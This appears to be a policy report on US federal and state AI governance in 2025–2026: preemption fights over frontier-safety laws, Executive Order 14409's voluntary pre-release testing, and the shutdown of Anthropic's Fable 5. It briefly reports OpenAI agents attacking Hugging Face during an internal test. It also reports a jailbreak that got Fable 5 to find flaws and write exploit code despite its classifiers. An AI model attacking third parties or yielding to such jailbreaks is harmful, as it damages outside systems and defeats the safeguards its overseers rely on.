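The administration's case rested heavily on competition with other countries, above all China. In the plan's introduction, which the think tank CNAS annotated in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House compares AI to the space race and argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. If that is right, even a modest delay could set the United States back, and a rule written early may target the wrong risks.

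The argument works better against licensing, or against dozens of conflicting rules, than against the reporting duty that Trump removed. A company that reported a training run did not have to wait for permission. It is also not obvious how a report to the Commerce Department would help a Chinese competitor, unless the information leaked. A leak was a real risk, because details of unreleased models and their security would be valuable to a spy.

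By repealing the order, the government gave up a right to information. Biden had wanted to see test results on, among other things, "the discovery of software vulnerabilities", the ability that made Claude Mythos so alarming in April 2026. Anthropic would have had to report those results if the order had still been in force and the model's training had passed the threshold. The repeal may have made little difference in the case of Mythos, because Anthropic was talking to the government anyway. It would matter more with a developer that wanted to withhold bad results.

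By June 2026 the administration wanted some of this information back. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some tasks in Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary early access to new models, resemble tasks in the order Trump had revoked.

Just Security criticised what remained after the repeal, arguing that the Commerce Department might have no option except private, one-off directives unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules. Such directives, it said, leave other companies and the public guessing about the threat. The argument is persuasive, but restoring Biden's order would not have solved the problem, because reports alone would not have established when officials could stop a model or how a company could appeal.

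One critic, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised six parts of the Action Plan that it thought increased oversight, and singled out the research on interpretability and control. It objected to the requirement that federal agencies buy only "objective" language models. It also objected to the funding restrictions on states with "onerous" AI rules, which it thought could alienate Republicans who value state autonomy.

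## The campaign against state AI laws

Trump's repeal of Biden's reporting rule left the United States with no federal duty specific to developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, and Congress passed no statute to replace it. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on catastrophic risks from these models, which are the main binding safety rules that American developers face. If Congress preempted these laws without replacing them, most of those duties would disappear.

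The administration and its allies have been trying to curb state AI laws since mid-2025. In early December 2026 all three of these laws still stood.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

The three laws mostly require developers to plan and report. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both passed in 2025, make developers of large advanced models write protocols for preventing a catastrophe, such as a biological weapons attack, a power outage or a large-scale hack, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026). California's law took effect in January 2026. It protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives them 72 hours. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can cost up to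 $1 million, as the news site The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, borrows from the other two laws and adds a yearly independent audit of whether a developer is following its own policies. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the audits start in 2028 and that no other state requires them.

None of the three laws appears to require a shutdown capability, since the duties described above cover protocols, reports and audits. California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A developer could still include a shutdown procedure in its protocol, and an Illinois auditor could then check whether the company had followed it, but the company would decide what the procedure said.

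### The Senate vote of July 2025

Republicans first tried to hold back state laws through Trump's "big, beautiful bill", a large tax and spending bill. The Senate Commerce Committee released its text on 5 June 2025, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. It set a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but the Senate version was weaker than that word suggests, because states that regulated AI would only have lost access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

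Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated with Ted Cruz of Texas, a fellow Republican, to cut the moratorium from ten years to five. The talks failed, and Blackburn joined two Democrats and another Republican in an amendment to delete the whole provision, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports that one of the Democrats, Maria Cantwell, had called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids", a reference to the law that protects online platforms from much of the liability for what their users post.

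The Senate adopted the amendment removing the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it. Even Cruz, who had spent weeks trying to save the moratorium, voted to delete it. The count is a poor guide to how many senators opposed preemption in principle, because Republicans had little reason to go on record for a losing provision once the compromise had collapsed. Trump signed the bill without the moratorium on 4 July, according to *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* on the legal blog Inside Privacy.

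By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Trump acted before Congress did.

### The December 2025 order

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Since Trump could not override state laws himself, the order directed federal agencies to pressure the states until Congress passed a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

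The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force could argue that a law interfered with interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations overrode it, or that it was unlawful for some other reason.

The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The second category could matter a great deal for frontier safety, because the California and New York laws mostly require disclosure. But the only state law the order named was Colorado's, which is about discrimination by algorithms.

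Under the order, states on the list would become ineligible, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", for some funds from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme, a $42 billion scheme to bring fast internet to places without it. They would lose "non-deployment" funds, which pay for things other than building the networks. Agencies were also to consider attaching conditions to other grants. A state that already had an offending law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted.

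The Federal Trade Commission was also to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard that would preempt conflicting state standards. The FCC's 90-day time limit would begin only when the Commerce Department published its list.

The order's exemptions apply only to the bill that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress. They cover child safety, most rules on data centres, and how state governments buy and use AI, but they do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law. The White House said that it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, but the order does not include that assurance. The exemptions do not cover frontier safety laws.

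The order gives officials no power over any AI system. It binds federal agencies, and a state can keep enforcing its law unless a court or Congress intervenes. The privacy group EPIC was still making that point almost a year later, in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order came four months before Trump's remark, so the remark did not prompt it.

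### The lawsuits

On 24 April 2026, nine days after the Fox broadcast, the federal government took its first court action against a state AI law since the order. The Justice Department (2026) asked to join, on xAI's side, a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company had filed on 9 April to block Colorado's law. That law requires companies to make disclosures and take steps against discrimination if their algorithms help decide on mortgages, university places or jobs. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups while exempting discrimination meant to advance "diversity".

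It is unclear whether the Justice Department joined the case under the December order. Its announcement mentions neither the order nor the task force, and officials did not respond when Axios asked about the connection for *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In mid-June the Associated Press still reported that the White House had given no indication that it would go to court to enforce the order. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, says the case "could well be a product" of the order. The department's wording favours that view, because a senior department lawyer said Colorado's law would make models "produce false results", the same objection to the law that appears in the order.

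Colorado had repealed the law by July. A new administration proposal against state AI laws still cited it, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a federal judge was considering whether to suspend the ban. The department's position is hard to reconcile with the promise to leave consumer and child protection alone. Neither lawsuit involved the frontier safety laws of California, New York or Illinois.

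### The broadband money

The Commerce Department missed its March deadline for the list of onerous state AI laws, which was still unpublished after the Colorado intervention, according to Jenner & Block. The notice linking broadband money to AI laws was also due in March and did not appear. On 30 June Arielle Roth, who heads the agency running the broadband programme, told a House subcommittee that there was "no final decision" on it, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

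Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, objected at the hearing that Congress had paid for broadband and "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". She has a good argument. As Lawfare points out, the order relies on the parts of the broadband statute that govern how states' plans are approved and how states may use the money. Stretching those provisions to cover AI policy would invite a lawsuit from the first state to lose funds.

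In September the agency said that some of the remaining $21 billion would go to homes and businesses that still lacked service, and that it would issue guidance on other uses once it knew how much that service would cost. Deciding which places qualify, taking bids and approving the plans could take up to 277 days, or until about June 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that a group of senators from both parties wrote to complain at the end of September.

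The delay affects states regardless of their AI laws. New Mexico, for example, was waiting for $293 million, about 43% of its total, according to News From The States' *Regulating AI could threaten federal broadband funding*. No state is publicly known to have lost money because of an AI law.

The threat may have made some legislators hesitate. Still, the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, told the Associated Press that states introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, some of them from Republicans. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill, said of her state, "we're pretty independent". The bill passed almost unanimously.

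### The March 2026 recommendations and the bills in Congress

On 20 March 2026, the White House published the legislative recommendations that the order had called for. It wrote that Congress "should preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens", as quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the White House specifically wanted to preempt state regulation of AI development. That would probably cover most of SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts, since they regulate the companies that build models. The White House also asked Congress to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. The recommendations are a non-binding list with no instructions to agencies, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

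Blackburn, who had led the vote against the moratorium, was by then working on her own preemption bill. Two days before the White House acted, she released a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act. Alston & Bird found it broadly in line with the White House's priorities, although it differed on copyright and developers' liability and would have repealed Section 230.

The most detailed proposal came from the House in early June. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Mollenkamp describes in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. For three years, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize"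 the California, New York and Illinois safety laws, but the draft does not distinguish between federalizing those laws and preempting them.

Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would replace the state duties with federal ones. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days and imminent risks within 24 hours. They would also have to hire CAISI-licensed auditors to check on them twice a year. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could enforce the standards. The draft is tougher than the state laws on audits and fines, but its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is longer than New York's 72 hours. Mollenkamp does not mention any power to halt a model or any reference by the sponsors to Trump's remark.

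| Proposal | Sponsor | What would happen to state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Senate Republicans | States that regulate AI lose access to a $500 million fund for ten years | Deleted 99–1 |
| Trump America AI Act, March 2026 | Blackburn | National framework close to the White House's priorities | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan | Three-year preemption of laws on model development | Not enacted |
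| Online safety package, June 2026 | Blackburn, with the White House | Three-year preemption in exchange for online safety laws | Not enacted |

Members of both parties sharply criticized the House draft. Trahan later proposed a different bill that would leave stronger state laws in place.

### The arguments over a national standard

The practical case for a single standard is that a developer usually serves the same model to the whole country from the same computers, so it will probably follow one state's strict rule everywhere. In a letter reported by S&P Global, Representatives Evans and Langworthy complained that the RAISE Act makes New York a "de facto national regulator". Voters in Texas have no say over New York's laws. States also enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before. Trump's order argues that a patchwork of state laws hurts start-ups most and could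 make the United States lose its lead over its rivals.

The argument is stronger against state AI laws in general than against the three frontier laws. New York's law would not apply to a start-up, because a start-up does not have $500 million in revenue. The three laws are also similar, since Illinois copied much of its text from the other two. Where they differ, a company can often satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest requirement, for instance by reporting every incident within 72 hours.

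Opponents reply that preemption would remove the only binding safeguards. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the House draft a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. He argued that states had been a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled. This objection seems decisive against the 2025 moratorium, which offered no federal safety rules in return, but less decisive against the House draft, which would keep most of the duties and strengthen some.

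The House draft would take away states' ability to respond to new developments for three years, which is a long time in this field. If another jump in ability like the one Mythos made in hacking came during that time, only Congress could write new rules for developers, and its record on AI gives little reason to expect it to act quickly.

None of the state laws requires a kill switch, but preemption could prevent a state from creating one. Under the House draft, a state law that made developers build a shutdown mechanism into their models would probably count as regulating development and so be preempted. A law that let state officials suspend a dangerous service might survive as a rule on deployment. The courts would have to settle where development ends and deployment begins.

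Some state leaders are open to federal regulation of frontier AI. In November 2026 the National Governors Association called for a federal framework for national risks, with states protecting consumers, workers and children, according to *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under that division, the federal government could take over regulating frontier AI, the subject of SB 53, if Congress passed a law.

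### The White House's position after 15 April

The White House continued to pursue preemption after Trump's answer to Bartiromo. The Justice Department challenged Colorado's law nine days later. On 10 June, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) relayed an Axios report that the White House was negotiating with Blackburn and other senators to block state AI regulation for three years. That same month, the White House told the Associated Press that it was "eager to work with partners" to enact its March framework, which centres on preemption. The July proposal and the Minnesota filing in August also suggest that it had not dropped the policy.

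The White House became more willing to bargain. In return for the three years, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act, which restricts AI copies of people's voices and likenesses, and a federal age-verification rule. Free speech groups objected to the package. These federal rules would address children and impersonation, but none would help anyone stop a dangerous model. The March recommendations had already paired preemption with protections for children, so the June offer probably had more to do with winning Senate votes than with anything Trump said on Fox.

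## Executive Order 14409 and early government access to new models

About two weeks after Trump's answer on Fox Business, White House officials were discussing how the government could examine powerful AI models before their release. These discussions led to Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, twelve days after cancelling an earlier signing. The order invites developers to show new models to the government but gives officials no power to block them.

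### First steps after the interview

In late April, officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. The White House's cyber office was also working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models for safety before federal, state and local governments used them. The administration had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company's presence was a sign of improving relations.

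On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their powerful models. The AI Action Plan had recommended such tests in July 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) therefore somewhat overstates the shift when it calls the announcement "a sharp change" from the White House's earlier approach.

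The department's web page about the agreements disappeared within days, and officials did not immediately explain why. The link later led to CAISI's website, according to a Reuters report in ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

### The signing that Trump cancelled

The White House planned a signing ceremony for 21 May and invited technology executives. Some were already travelling to Washington when Trump called it off (Fortune, 2026). "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," he told reporters in the Oval Office that day (SiliconANGLE, *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback*, 2026). He added that he did not want to do anything that would stop the United States from leading the world, and China in particular, in AI (Burg, *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI*, 2026).

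Three opponents of the order had spoken to Trump in the preceding hours: David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI; Mark Zuckerberg of Meta; and Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) places all three conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. An unnamed source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation", and dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". ("Doomers" is a mocking name for people who think AI may destroy humanity.) SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, named the same three men as opponents and said that OpenAI had supported the order.

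These accounts rely on unnamed people, some of whom plainly disliked the order, so they may exaggerate how much the calls mattered. Trump may already have had doubts. Either way, his stated worry about falling behind China would apply even more strongly to a law that let officials shut models down. Nothing he said that day suggests he saw the order as a way to carry out his April answer.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

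The draft had two parts, one on cybersecurity and one on "covered frontier models", according to a CNN description in Open Magazine's *Trump Administration Eyes Government Screening of Frontier AI Models Ahead of Launch*. The final order kept both. The clearest change was a cut in the period of government access from up to 90 days to up to 30, as Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic announced Mythos 5 63 days after Mythos Preview, so a full 90-day review under the draft could have lasted longer than a model's time as the company's best.

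Reports disagree about whether the draft's 90-day review would have been mandatory. The Next Web describes it as mandatory. Particle.news' *Trump Postpones AI Executive Order After Tech Leaders Raise Concerns*, a summary of other outlets' coverage, describes it as voluntary and reports that the draft already ruled out mandatory licensing. A voluntary review is more likely, because it fits the April accounts of officials who wanted access without a power to block, and because a compulsory review would have needed a statute.

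Trump's staff may also have softened the wording. The commentator binarybreakaway points out in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* that the draft reportedly told the government to "vet the national security risks" of frontier models, and that the final text has no such language. But the signed order still tells agencies to "assess the advanced cyber capabilities" of models, which is a similar but narrower task.

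### How early access works

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the system. They had to create a classified benchmarking process to test how good a model is at hacking and related tasks, and choose the score or other threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting White House advisers, the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and others.

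The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator like NIST. The NSA has expertise in hacking, but it also breaks into foreign computers, so a model that finds unknown software flaws may interest it as a tool as well as a threat. The order does not mention CAISI, although it requires consultation with CAISI's parent body, NIST.

A developer first asks the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Rules for this access protect the company's secrets and guard against hackers and disloyal insiders. The order sets no length for the partner stage, which comes before public release, although news reports often describe the government's access period as 30 days before public release.

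The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order's stated reasons for giving them early access are to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen critical infrastructure. A power company could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before criminals had a model as capable. The order also asks officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models. Bessent and Powell wanted something similar from the large banks in April.

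Trusted partners could also benefit commercially, since they get to use a leading model before their competitors do. The order contains no criteria for choosing between applicants.

The threshold covers only hacking, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or to evade a developer's control would not qualify a model. Biden's order required companies to report on models with any of these abilities. Trump's order goes further in one respect, because officials can test a model themselves instead of reading what the company found. But participation is voluntary, so a developer with alarming results can avoid the tests. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the danger.

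### Repairing flaws and prosecuting hackers

The order also gave the Treasury Department 30 days to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with other agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, so that organisations don't unknowingly scan the same system, and to check that reported flaws are real. It then decides which repairs are most urgent and helps to distribute them.

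This could do more than a kill switch against the danger Bartiromo described. Once a bank has repaired a flaw, no model can exploit it, not even a private copy run by criminals. But a model may find flaws much faster than people can fix them. The Congressional Research Service also noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and warned that a central store of sensitive data would attract attackers.

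Another section tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers. It cites existing laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud, as the law firm summary on Mondaq explains, and creates no new crime. It expressly covers people who use AI agents to get data illegally. Prosecutors can charge the person behind an attack, but the order gives them no way to switch off the agent. It is also unclear how the section would apply to a developer whose agents attacked someone by accident, because computer crimes generally require intent.

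### What officials could do after a bad test

If the NSA found during the 30 days that a new model could break into well-defended banks, officials could tell the developer, which might add safeguards or postpone the launch. They could also use the clearinghouse to get the most serious flaws fixed and advise against giving the model to particular partners. If the developer still wanted to release the model, the order would give officials no way to block the release. By its own terms, the section on frontier models does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order does not cover withdrawing a model after release either.

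Trump gave up little by including that clause. Just Security argued that he could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, that the order relies on no such statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt. The clause was mainly a promise to the industry about how officials would use the order.

The promise was limited, however, because the clause covers only what that section authorises, and the order's closing provisions preserve every power agencies have under other laws. Officials who learned something worrying from a voluntary test could therefore turn to export controls, which the Commerce Department used ten days later when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That possibility could discourage the developers whose models most need testing from sharing them, although a company might also expect worse treatment if it kept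 a dangerous model to itself.

The order provides no way to appeal the NSA's designation, though a developer that disagreed with it could refuse to take part. Under the closing provisions, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company would have to sue under some other law if officials kept its model for longer than 30 days or let details of the model leak.

### Mentions of a kill switch

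The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, presents the order as the next step after the repeal of Biden's AI policies, the 2025 Action Plan, the December order against state laws and the March 2026 recommendations to Congress. It contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's partnership with industry. Neither the fact sheet nor the order mentions a kill switch or the Fox Business interview.

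The order was less consistent than that history makes it look, because an administration that only wanted government to stay out of the way would not have asked for early access to new models. The order is almost entirely about hacking, so Mythos is a better explanation for it than the interview.

In a memorandum signed on 5 June, Trump directed national security agencies to make sure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as the Congressional Research Service quotes it. This comes a little closer to a kill switch, since a system that nobody can halt is hardly controllable. But the memorandum applies only to the government's own use of AI, so it would not affect a private company's customers.

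### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

By late June, before the new system was in place, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 and had been previewing it to the government for about a month. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to release it first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

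OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 24 June. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it, according to the same source. Altman told his staff that day that the release would be limited at the government's request, The Information reported.

Two days later OpenAI released the three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna, to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each participant. OpenAI's announcement says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI would still be choosing its own customers if it only sent officials a list, but not if it needed approval for each name.

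OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not restrictions this severe. It thought Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out a whole attack, and did not reach "critical", a danger level in the company's own safety policy. OpenAI also objected to the procedure, writing that this kind of government access should not become "the long-term default" because it kept good tools from people who defend computer systems, among others. The company had accepted the limits as the quickest route to a wide release.

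CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead, which Axios reported the next day in *Scoop* (2026). The public launch followed on 9 July, weeks later than OpenAI had planned, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

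A White House official rejected the phrase "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". That accurately describes the law, but it is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's reported wish for each part of government to approve the model.

The government had preview access for about a month, followed by a small group of partners and then everyone else, a sequence similar to the one in the order. But the order's framework did not yet exist, and CAISI did the reported testing, although the order gives the NSA director the main decision. The limits lasted 13 days and were much less disruptive than the withdrawal of Fable 5, because they delayed wider access to a new model rather than switching off something people already relied on.

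### Whether developers could really refuse

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order claimed to set up voluntary testing but "was really establishing a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". It cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* later called the framework voluntary "in name only". When Trump signed the order, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had already asked whether officials would use early access to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions.

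According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI presented its staged release as voluntary, unlike the order Anthropic had received. The company had also begun working with officials before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation.

Government pressure may partly explain why OpenAI agreed to the limits, which it did less than two weeks after the government had in effect taken a competitor's best products off the market. But that pressure came from the Commerce Department's export powers and would have existed even if Trump had never signed Executive Order 14409. "De facto licensing" is a reasonable description of how the government treated two companies in June, but a poor one of the order itself, which a developer could ignore without breaking any law.

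The two cases showed other developers what to expect. On 21 July Google announced that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

### The framework that the White House kept private

Officials negotiated the promised framework with the industry during July. They discussed tests, timetables and who should have access, and expected to announce something within days, according to a Financial Times account in The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline but would not reveal its contents (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)).

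The next day, officials went through the AI framework at the White House with invited companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and some smaller firms. The companies could read the final text but could not scan or photograph it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the government did not intend to publish it.

It is uncertain whether all these companies have joined, because the White House has not published a list. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the firms at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, names the six large companies as participants. Others may stay out because they know too little about the arrangement, a concern people in the industry expressed to Semafor.

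Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some details on 4 August, citing people briefed on the text. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a national security risk, but it does not clearly define either condition. Several officials conduct the review, and no single agency is in charge. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a highly secure environment with detailed records of who uses it, and the developer's own employees have limited access.

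The limit on employees is the closest the framework comes to a stop, since it would restrict how a company uses its own model. Nolan notes that many earlier proposals for AI rules overlooked this kind of internal use. But the limit would begin late, because officials asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so during an internal test involving an unreleased model, so a review just before launch would probably have come too late to prevent that attack.

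A bigger gap is that the framework leaves out open-weight models, and expressly avoids restricting them once their developers have released them. Officials told the companies that they might include open models later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The exclusion suits the Action Plan's goal of spreading American open models, but it exempts the models for which safety testing before release matters most, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. It also leaves out the strongest Chinese open models, though their developers would have been unlikely to volunteer them to the NSA.

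Some makers of open models had a different worry, that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval, even though going through the review is not supposed to count as approval.

People who otherwise disagree about regulation criticized the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants less regulation, feared a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than anything Biden had done. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who had co-written the House preemption draft, wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public.

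It makes sense to keep the exact tests secret, because developers who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn what the NSA considers dangerous. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, accepted that argument for the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". His distinction seems right, since the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and a company can hardly plan a launch around rules it has never seen. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the text.

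Even companies inside the process remained unsure about the framework. In September a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling developers "you know what I mean". The framework also lacked a process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that their advanced models caused before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The White House said it was still working with the industry on how to carry out the framework. It had still not published the text in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers or who may read it.

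## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched both off for everyone that night, and Fable 5 stayed off until 1 July. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

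### The launch and Amazon's warning

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use Anthropic's models to find and repair flaws in important software. Fable 5 was for the general public. To stop the public from using the model's hacking ability, Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything harmful.

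The government knew about the launch in advance. American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told Freifeld of Reuters that the government had approved the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports only that Anthropic gave notice several times and officials did not object.

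Officials already had doubts about how Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners. They had approved a list of 111 organisations, and the company later told them that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) attributes this account to The Washington Post, which also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, Amazon's warning gave officials an opportunity to do what part of the government already wanted.

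Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company. In the days after the launch, its researchers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had led the response to Mythos since April.

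Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic and the administration give different accounts of that Friday. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. An administration official said talks had begun early that day and gone on for hours. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote on X that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

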